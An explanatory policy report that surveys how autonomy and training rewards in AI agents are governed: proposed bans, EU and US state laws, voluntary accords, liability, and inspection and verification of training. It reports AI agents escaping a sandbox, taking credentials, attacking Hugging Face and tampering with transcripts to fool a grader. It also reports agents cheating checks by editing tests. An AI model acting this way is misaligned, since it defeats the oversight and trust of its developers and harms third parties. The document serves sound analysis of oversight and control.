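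The paper also acknowledges that it doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or interactions between predictors. It specifies what converting raw text into labelled statements must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces plans for experiments to test the assumptions. Anyone who builds the full system will also have to train it differently from how leading models are usually trained, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes about most designs that aim for safety guarantees.

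### Whether repeated prediction creates an agent

A simple program could combine with Scientist AI to form an agent in the ordinary sense. The program queries Scientist AI for the command most likely to lead to a repair that passes the tests, runs that command, adds the output to the next query, and repeats. Scientist AI still has no memory between queries, but the program supplies one.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and warned that a user could do it by accident. One of their precautions is to ask the system about an imaginary world in which someone deletes its answer before anyone sees it. But the program's purpose is to act on the answers. The 2026 theorem covers only the predictor, not agents that people build around it.

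Such an agent could still be easier to govern than one whose goals came from reinforcement learning. People could read its goal in its program, and they could query the predictor about the harm a plan would do. If someone asked for the plan most likely to keep all tests passing for a year, an honest predictor might rank taking over the computer that runs the tests as the best plan. When queried about harm, it would also report that this plan was probably harmful. The agent's safety would then depend on whether its program checked plans for harm, how accurate the predictor's answer was and what limit people had set. LawZero says it is currently researching agents of this kind.

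Even a system that only makes forecasts can affect the world. If it publishes a 90% chance of a run on a bank, customers may panic and make the forecast come true, while a forecast of 5% might have kept them calm. Either forecast could be accurate once published. Bengio and colleagues would have separate code choose between them using explicit criteria. Someone must still decide those criteria, and in this example the decision could determine whether the bank fails.

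A ban on long-term planning agents might well cover a predictor with such a program around it, even if the predictor itself has no goal, because the definition concerns what the whole algorithm does.

### Two other places to draw the line

In the essay "Keep the Future Human" (2025), Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, objects to systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. The institute's podcast about the essay, *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)*, summarises his view that unchecked development of such systems will "almost inevitably" lead to human replacement. This claim is much stronger than Cohen's, which applies only to agents that meet certain assumptions.

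A rule against combining Aguirre's three properties would still allow systems that lack one of them. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive, and a chatbot without tools may know about nearly everything but can't act. Bengio and colleagues argued similarly in 2025 that removing any one of their three ingredients of agency would prevent most of the danger. However, autonomy is the easiest of Aguirre's properties to add later. A user can give a general and intelligent model tools and permission to run unsupervised in an afternoon, so the rule would have to cover what people do with a model after its release.

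In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Their argument doesn't depend on AI having superhuman planning ability. A language model's mistake in conversation produces a wrong answer, but a model that can choose tools may also pick the wrong one, and its errors can build on each other over many steps. An attacker may also hijack an agent and make it leak private information, which can lead to financial loss or further attacks.

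Mitchell and colleagues based this analysis on claims about agents that they collected from research, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. The analysis is a useful list of what could go wrong, but it doesn't measure how quickly the risks grow. Some benefits also grow with autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues include among these that an agent that needs less guidance can do more for a user with a disability.

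Mitchell and colleagues use a five-level scale of autonomy. At the first level, a model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses how to use tools, and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it creates and runs new code. They oppose only the fifth level and prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, over which people keep some control.

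Coding agents are hard to place on either side of this line. They routinely create and run code, which puts them at the top of the scale. But elsewhere the paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", and a sandbox is such a constraint. On that definition, whether an agent is fully autonomous depends partly on how good its sandbox is. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues worked when they wrote the paper.

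### What each proposal would forbid, allow and cost

| Proposal | What it would forbid | What it would allow | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Long-term planning agents above a capability threshold | Less capable planners, pure imitators of people, agents with short horizons | Losing harmless agents above the threshold; reporting and controls on computing power |
| Aguirre | Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Systems that lack one of these, such as self-driving cars | Losing general agents that could do skilled work alone |
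| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that can write and run code beyond set limits | Agents under some human control | People's time for supervision; stronger sandboxes |
| Scientist AI | Nothing, since it is a design and not a ban | Forecasts, scientific hypotheses, checks on other AI systems | Developing a new kind of training; running a highly capable guard alongside every agent |

How disruptive Mitchell and colleagues' rule would be depends on how a regulator interpreted it. If it covered every agent that creates and runs code, it would end much of the current use of agents, especially in software engineering. If it covered only agents that can get past their limits, it would mainly require developers to build better sandboxes and test them. The second reading would be far less disruptive, and it would address the failure that OpenAI had. But human control does little if people approve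 nearly every request without reading it, as many Claude Code users may do.

Scientist AI would be expensive to develop, and it would not stop others from building agents, which many customers may prefer because agents get more done. Its value is clearer as a guard that checks every action an agent takes. A reliable guard would probably have blocked the commands on Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI already had monitors that it chose not to run on that test, so a better guard would have helped only if OpenAI had switched it on.

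Cohen and colleagues' ban would do less about incidents like that one. Nobody has set its threshold, so it isn't clear whether the research model would have exceeded it. The ban is meant for later agents that no sandbox or guard could contain. If such agents are possible, waiting for a serious incident before setting a limit would be very risky, because people might not be able to stop the agent that caused it. But the ban would give up a great deal for little extra safety if containment keeps improving as fast as agents do.

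## What companies, laws and voluntary agreements now decide

Most of the main laws and agreements in place in December 2026 regulate how people use AI systems, or require developers to write documents and report accidents. None of them forbids an agent because it plans too well or too far ahead. Developers still make most decisions about autonomy and nearly all decisions about reward signals.

### Developers' rules for their own models

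OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's rules first, then those of the business that builds on the model, then the user's. Since autumn 2025, the document has also covered agents' autonomy. An agent should agree with the user on the scope of a task, including which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop unless the user approves more work. It may not widen that scope by itself or adopt goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or collecting credentials and computing power.

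Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining priorities than on specific rules. For now, it puts support for human oversight above Claude's other ethical judgements. Claude may openly refuse to do something it considers wrong, but it may not resist correction by lying, sabotaging work or trying to escape. Anthropic, which keeps the decision for itself, says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

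Both companies use these documents in training, so the documents influence which behaviour earns a high score. But they describe the behaviour each company wants, and the actual reward may reinforce something else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected credentials and went far beyond their task, both of which the Model Spec forbids. Each company can also rewrite its document at any time, and neither publishes its full reward function.

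### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses both autonomy and what a model optimises, but in separate provisions that cover different systems.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These are systems used in listed fields such as hiring and education, and in certain regulated products. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, override its output and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

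An explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, goes a little further by calling for systems to have, where appropriate, built-in constraints that they cannot override. Such constraints are similar to the access limits and spending caps that work whatever the model does. However, a recital only guides the interpretation of the law and creates no duty.

Article 14 would normally not cover a coding agent at an ordinary software company, but it might cover the same agent if it worked as a safety component of an electricity grid. Even then, the article mainly ensures that people can oversee the system. Providers must help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but awareness may not be enough. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command they could have refused.

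The article also doesn't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and August 2028 for those in regulated products. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. By October 2026, they had published one of these standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

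*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, the reasons for key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". *Annex IV* contains the same duty for high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them.

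This is the closest current law comes to requiring a Reward Report, but it is much weaker. The developer need only provide the information "as applicable" and as suits the model's size and risk. A company might write that it optimised a model for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, which would be true of almost any chatbot, and leave out the thumbs-up clicks that helped make GPT-4o flatter people. A useful description would include each reward, its weight and its known failures. The public doesn't see the document. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers provide it to the EU's AI Office on request.

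The definition of a general-purpose model leaves another gap because it excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. About 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. The documentation duty probably wouldn't have covered that model, even though a regulator would want to understand its training most of all.

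### The EU's code on loss of control

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. In its transparency chapter, signatories commit to keeping their model documentation up to date (European Commission, 2025). For a model that changes as often as Cursor's, someone would have to decide which changes are large enough to document.

The code's safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals and the pursuit of power. Signatories must set their own limit on acceptable risk in advance and explain it to the AI Office. They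 must also test the model, and hold it back or restrict it if the risk exceeds that limit.

The code treats autonomy as something that can make a model riskier, but sets no limit on it. It also mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an emerging safeguard, but doesn't forbid developers from rewarding or penalising that reasoning. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both companies must still obey the Act.

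Signing doesn't prove that a company complies. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't yet requested any for general-purpose models.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for the most capable models, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model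 gets around oversight.

A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore enforces only the limits on autonomy that a company chooses to write into its framework. A company can promise little from the start, or weaken a promise later if it publishes its reasons. The maximum penalty is also small, well below what experts think OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

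Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would count. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, which this one didn't. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the agents tampered with their transcripts, and ExploitGym wasn't designed to provoke that. But they were trying to fool a grader, and it is debatable whether this made a catastrophe more likely.

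New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so if the incident had qualified, it would have had until about 4 August to report it under California's deadline and until 23 July under New York's. Neither law regulates reward signals, although a company might mention them in its framework.

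The federal government may eventually replace these state laws or extend them to the whole country. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which a federal law would codify recent and pending state laws. Khan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders that week, and that the White House had issued its order on advanced AI the day before the blueprint. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) dates the order to 2 June. The order created a government review of frontier models before release, but developers' participation is voluntary.

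### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the administration now prefers for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company should have:

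1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

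The second layer addresses a failure OpenAI had in July, when it didn't run its monitors on the test that went wrong. A team responsible for checking which runs had monitoring might well have noticed. However, the accord's promise to monitor might not cover ExploitGym, because it was an internal evaluation, which is neither training nor deployment in the usual sense. The general promise to stop models from hacking would cover it.

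The accord does not limit autonomy or set rules about rewards. An auditor would check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so weak controls that work as intended could pass.

The accord also has no enforcement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signers say it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but that they will follow them regardless. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility.

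A promise without penalties can still matter, because employees can cite it when they argue with management, and a board that has set up the committee will find it harder to claim later that it wasn't told about a problem. But a company under pressure to release a model could drop any of the four layers without breaking the law.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call. Its full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord, and no Chinese company signed either.

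The Paris Call deals with autonomy more directly than the accord. It names risks from growing autonomy and from misalignment, including loss of control. Developers promise to build fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Such a mechanism would have been relevant in July, but the lack of one was not OpenAI's main problem, since staff could have stopped the run in June and decided not to. The words "within their control" exclude copies of a model that other people download and run themselves, which matters for signers like Mistral that release their models' weights.

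Under the Paris Call, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and governments recognise a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. The signers also want to share timely information about "AI control incidents", and governments promise whistleblowers confidential channels. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacks teeth, which seems a fair description of its legal force. Its value will depend on whether the signers build the common evaluation framework it promises.

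### Laws against particular aims

A few laws and proposals restrict what a product may be for, which comes closer to regulating the reward signal.

The clearest example is in the draft rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, that China's internet regulator published in December 2025. The draft forbids providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or inducing addiction. Whether a provider breaks this rule therefore depends on what it intends. But a company's planning documents would probably set a target for minutes of use per day rather than mention addiction, and the company might sincerely believe that people stayed because they enjoyed the conversation. To apply such a rule to training, an inspector would need to know whether longer use raises a model's reward, or affects which version the company releases.

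The EU's AI Act avoids part of this difficulty. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. A regulator can therefore act without proving what the developer wanted or reading the reward function. But it has to show that the distortion led people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that these decisions caused or were likely to cause significant harm. That is hard to show when a chatbot does a little harm to each of many people.

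California and New York have taken a third approach in their laws on children's social media. Both restrict "addictive feeds" for minors without a parent's consent, and define such a feed roughly as one that selects posts using information about the user or their device. The laws are easier to enforce because they don't refer to the company's aim, so an inspector only has to find out which data go into the selection. But the definition can cover a personalised feed that nobody finds addictive, and it misses a chatbot that keeps a teenager talking through flattery, because a chatbot isn't a feed.

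California has also tried to regulate what chatbots optimise for. A 2025 bill, AB 1064, came close to a rule on reward signals. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety, or optimise engagement at the expense of the required safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might amount to a ban on children using such products. California did pass a milder law, SB 243, which limits the effects of rewarding chatbots for engagement without banning the practice. It requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

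### Liability for an agent's acts

Even where no rule forbids giving an AI system a particular reward or permission, a court may still make someone pay for the harm that results. A court can't usefully fine a coding agent, so a person or company has to be liable.

Courts and legislators have so far been unreceptive to the argument that an AI system is itself responsible for the harm it causes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

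If a coding agent deleted a small company's customer database, the company might blame the developer for training an agent that takes reckless shortcuts. The developer might reply that the company switched on automatic approval and kept no backup. A court would probably look at the contract and at who could have prevented the loss most easily. The reward signal might become evidence, since a developer that knew its training favoured such shortcuts would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

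The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier by treating software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the software was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Member states must apply the directive to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not the loss of data used professionally, so the small company in the example would have to rely on other law.

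These cases each involve one agent and a known developer. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a user lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents from several other companies, and together they connect the user's house to a defence contractor's network. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can establish which one approved the connection.

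Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. They think the law needs both, because agents will increasingly make decisions that no person reviews, and penalizing people may not be enough to prevent the resulting harm. If agents pursue goals, the law could deter the agents themselves with penalties that obstruct those goals.

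Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", owned by people and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Each official act would need a digital certificate, which the AI manager could share with other agents in limited form, for example to let one spend up to $100. Anyone harmed could trace the act to the A-corp and its owners. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents to guard the A-corp's assets, keep out agents with other goals and avoid lawsuits, because they would need its money and computing power for their own goals. A-corps that did this badly would run out of money.

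The certificate should work well for contracts and payments, which need a valid signature, but less well for break-ins, since an agent can exploit a flaw in a server without a certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal mandates, but a mandate wouldn't by itself identify an agent that acted without its certificate.

Limited assets would also weaken the incentive. Suppose an A-corp owns $1 million and runs a 2% risk of causing $10 million in harm. A precaution that costs $50,000 and cuts the risk to 0.5% would prevent $150,000 of expected harm. But the A-corp can't lose more than it owns, so the precaution would save it only about $15,000, and it would do better to take the risk. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers could estimate the risk and charge accordingly. The incentive also works only if agents respond consistently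 to losing resources. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often sacrificed their own prospects to help others, so it would be unwise to rely on that yet.

In the Hugging Face case, thin identity was simple to establish because all of the roughly 700 agents belonged to OpenAI. Existing law can deal with such a case if the victim sues. Liability works less well for the catastrophes that worry Cohen and Osogami, because no company could pay for the damage and the courts might not survive to order payment.

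### What binds, and what it reaches

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Autonomy | Reward signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec and Claude's constitution | No; the company can change them | Yes, as intended behaviour | Indirectly, through training |
| AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems | No |
| AI Act, Annex XI | Yes | No | Documentation only |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Yes | No | Only if the result is harmful manipulation |
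| EU code of practice | No | Yes, as a source of risk | No direct limit |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Through the company's own framework and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much as in California | No |
| White House Accord | No | Monitoring, but no limit | No |
| Paris Call | No | Shutdown mechanisms | No |
| China's draft on human-like AI | Once adopted | No general limit | Forbids some design goals |
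| Addictive-feed laws | Yes | No | No; they restrict personalised selection |

Autonomy gets far more attention than reward signals, partly because users can see what a product is permitted to do, while a reward function is hard to see from outside and hard to describe in a statute. As a result, the law may eventually require a stop button on an agent in a hospital while no one outside the developer knows what its training rewarded.

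### Who should decide

Under these arrangements, company managers hold most of the authority. Supporters usually argue that managers know the systems best and can react quickly. OpenAI could change its monitoring rules within weeks of the attack, whereas the EU's oversight duty will apply more than three years after the AI Act became law. Critics object that the same managers profit from releasing models early, and that people who bear the risks have no vote.

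Experts could decide instead, through standards bodies or a regulator. This suits technical questions, such as how often a monitor must catch a planted attack, but the missed deadlines in Europe suggest that it can be slow. Experts also have no special authority on questions that depend on what people value, such as how much risk the public should accept in return for faster medical research.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that values enter even earlier, in the definition of general AI. Philosophers call intelligence a "thick" concept because the word both describes something and judges it to be good. OpenAI's charter defines general AI by economically valuable work, which treats other work as less important. Morris and colleagues object to using economic value alone, but they leave out physical tasks, which is also a value judgment. Such choices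 affect what companies build. If large companies alone make them, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue, the outcome reflects power rather than legitimacy. They want more democratic and participatory ways to decide which kinds of machine intelligence are worth having.

The argument is convincing about goals but doesn't provide a procedure. A public assembly could sensibly decide whether children's chatbots may be rewarded for engagement, but it could hardly review every penalty that Cursor adds to a training run. Elected governments can act for the public on more questions, though they may have aims of their own. The American government, for instance, is the natural enforcer of the White House Accord but also keenly promotes American AI.

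*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes that people keep authority over collective goals and acceptable risks, and that agents choose how to pursue those goals. In science, for example, a public body might decide that a disease deserves more research and set aside money for it. Agents would then form hypotheses, try competing approaches and coordinate the work, and they would earn rewards for progress that others had independently confirmed. The people who set the goals would have to answer to those affected by them.

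This would save people from having to approve thousands of small steps, which they do badly. But the line between ends and means is not always clear. In July, OpenAI's staff chose the end, which was to solve the test, and all of the harm came from the means. The limits on acceptable risk therefore have to rule out some means too, and someone has to enforce them while the agents work. A reward for confirmed progress that ignores the methods is also consequentialist in Marklund and colleagues' sense, and carries the dangers they describe. Törnberg acknowledges that such incentives could encourage agents to optimise too narrowly. He suggests testing different rules on matched groups of agents, and notes that experiments can show whether agents keep to a goal but not whether the goal is legitimate.

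People could also gradually lose control over which goals are pursued, by delegating one task at a time. A city might let one agent time its traffic lights, another rank its housing applications and a third draft its budget. After a few years, officials may find that they can't explain the results or do the work without the agents, even though nobody decided to put AI in charge.

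## How outsiders could check training and permissions

A rule about rewards or permissions does little unless someone outside the company can find out whether the company follows it. Even an honest developer's word isn't enough, because the developer may not know what happened in training. OpenAI didn't know that some of its graders had read its models' reasoning until it scanned its own past training runs. An inspector would need to examine the training and the running agent directly.

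### An inspection of the coding agent

Suppose an inspector visits the company that trained the bug-fixing agent to find out what the training rewarded and what the agent is now allowed to do. The inspector should start with a complete list of the training runs behind the model, including those of older models whose outputs became training data. If the list omits a run, later checks will miss its rewards. Comparing the list with the company's records of chip use would expose a large missing run, but a short reinforcement learning run at the end of training might use too little computing to be noticed.

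The inspector next checks the grader code. This agent's code is short, but the file the company provides may not be the one that ran during training. The inspector can test this by rescoring a random sample of stored attempts with the file and comparing the results with the recorded scores. If 1% of the recorded scores came from other code, a sample of 300 attempts would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If a model does the grading, the code contains little more than a prompt and the model's name, so the inspector would have to experiment, for example by submitting the same repair with and without a flattering comment in it.

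The company could also have falsified the recorded scores. In principle, an inspector could catch this by repeating part of the training. The inspector would start from a saved copy of the weights and redo one optimisation step with the recorded attempts and scores. The result should almost exactly match the weights that the company saved after that step, unless the company had trained on different scores. If the company had tampered with 3% of the steps, repeating 100 random ones would reveal it about 95% of the time. The main obstacle is storage. A copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, so the inspector would probably have to choose the steps during training and have the company save the weights only before and after those steps.

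The training environments (the bugs, their tests and the sandboxes) need a different kind of check. The inspector should try to earn a high score without repairing anything, for instance by writing the expected answers into the code. A company may have tens of thousands of environments, so the inspector would again take a sample. If 1% of them have such a flaw, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, but if the inspector recognises only half of these flaws, the chance of finding any falls to 78%. Some flaws look harmless until a model exploits them. For example, few reviewers would have guessed that agents could cheat a proof checker by redefining its notation.

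The inspector then needs samples of behaviour from early, middle and late in the run, with the scores they earned. These can help show how often passing attempts changed the test files, and whether that share rose. Any sample can miss rare cheating. Agents may also have tampered with the transcripts, as some did during the Hugging Face attack, so the inspector should compare transcripts with records that the agent can't reach, such as network logs kept on another machine.

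Rewards also change during training, as Cursor's did, so the final grader code may describe only the last few weeks of training. The inspector could find earlier edits in a version history, but would have to ask staff about decisions that didn't change the code, such as choosing the version of a chatbot that users liked best in a trial.

Permissions are easier to read than rewards, but an agent may be able to do more than its settings allow. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test had no direct internet access under their settings, yet they got out through a shared package service. The inspector should therefore run the agent in a copy of its usual environment and try the forbidden actions, such as sending a file to an outside address. The choice of environment matters because OpenAI's products had safeguards that its test lacked. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees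 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made the related point that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. Testing complete agents is still expensive, however.

Finally, the inspector checks the logs of what the agent did in use and who approved it. A log may show that the agent ran a setup script but not what the script did. The inspector also cannot assume that the company's own monitors caught everything important, since METR's October 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

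Even a thorough visit covers only the period before it. The company could change a permission the next morning, and a model like Cursor's could have new weights by then.

### The traces that computing power leaves

Every stage of that inspection depends on the company's cooperation, whereas checking computing power depends on it much less. AI chips come from a small number of manufacturers, fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity, all of which outsiders can count or measure to some degree. A reward function is only a few lines of text, so if the company started rewarding its coding agent for pleasing users rather than passing tests, its electricity use would stay about the same.

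Future chips could provide more detail themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that issue signed digital certificates about their work. The simplest certificate would record how much computation a training run used, which would suit laws with a computing threshold, like the EU's. A more informative one would classify the work, for example as training or deployment. The most ambitious would verify properties of the model or its training data. Only this last kind comes close to verifying the reward signal, and it would have to certify the code that produced each score, which may have run on an ordinary processor elsewhere.

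Reinforcement learning is difficult to recognise because so much of it consists of running the model. When a developer trains a model on existing text, the chips repeatedly process a batch and update the weights. The coding agent, by contrast, has to make ten attempts at each bug before each update, with many commands in each attempt. During these attempts, the chips generate text one piece at a time, as they do for a paying customer. If a batch takes 55 minutes to attempt and test, and the update takes five, a chip that does both jobs looks like part of an ordinary service for 92% of the hour. Developers can also use separate machines for the two jobs, so that the machines running the agent never perform an update. In Cursor's training on live use, the attempts are the customers' own sessions, so nothing about them could look unusual.

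Training keeps changing a model's weights, so changing weights are a possible sign of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests watching for these changes in a chip's memory, rates the feasibility as medium, and estimates that it would take under three years. It describes numerical precision as a less certain sign, because developers have trained large models at low precision too. Watching for weight changes should reveal reinforcement learning even on machines that only generate attempts, since these need new weights after every update. But a company that often updates its product would look similar.

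### What experiments have demonstrated

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to detect training from outside the chip. Kimpson clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia chip and recorded its electric current for 23.4 hours. A program learned how the current behaved during permitted work, which was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle, and raised an alarm when the current departed from those patterns. The program was given no examples of training, so the method didn't rely on predicting how someone might disguise it.

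The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. One disguise alternated training with ordinary use. The program caught all 188 such episodes in a day of recordings, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson compares the program with two earlier detectors that had learned from examples of training. They were 97% and 98% accurate, but one caught only 43% of training under a disguise it hadn't learned.

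The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which the inspector makes on the operator's own chip. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that it would flag 5% of one part of this recording. An operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can raise the threshold. Kimpson found that 18 stretches of training among 340 of permitted work, or 90 seconds in a recording of about half an hour, were enough to hide one form of concealed training completely. The program then gave no false alarms to warn the inspector, and it still caught undisguised training, so the equipment would have passed a simple test.

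This result is promising but narrow. Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the leading models, and didn't test an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector. The workloads included no reinforcement learning. Kimpson also counts a stretch as training only if it contains a complete update, and the machines that generate a coding agent's attempts may never perform one. The method might well catch the machines that do the updates, but the inspector would learn only that somebody was training a model, and would still have to see the grader code to know the purpose.

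### Evaluators who work inside the company

The findings of a single visit go out of date quickly, and measurements made from outside don't cover the reward signal, so some companies have begun to host embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting them and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei cites supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

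Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI followed on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Two of OpenAI's pilots deal directly with what training rewards. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR sample saved versions of the model, attempts from training and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within the agreed access. This access would cover several stages of the inspection above. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of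 whether training encourages a model to subvert the controls on it.

The terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, at about the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, saved versions, training data and records of changes to training | A handful of models, their reasoning text, and selected evaluations and transcripts |
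| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only internally |

The last restriction on Transluce could matter a lot, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Under these terms, Transluce couldn't have published its results on that model and would have had to give them privately to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is to receive an unredacted report.

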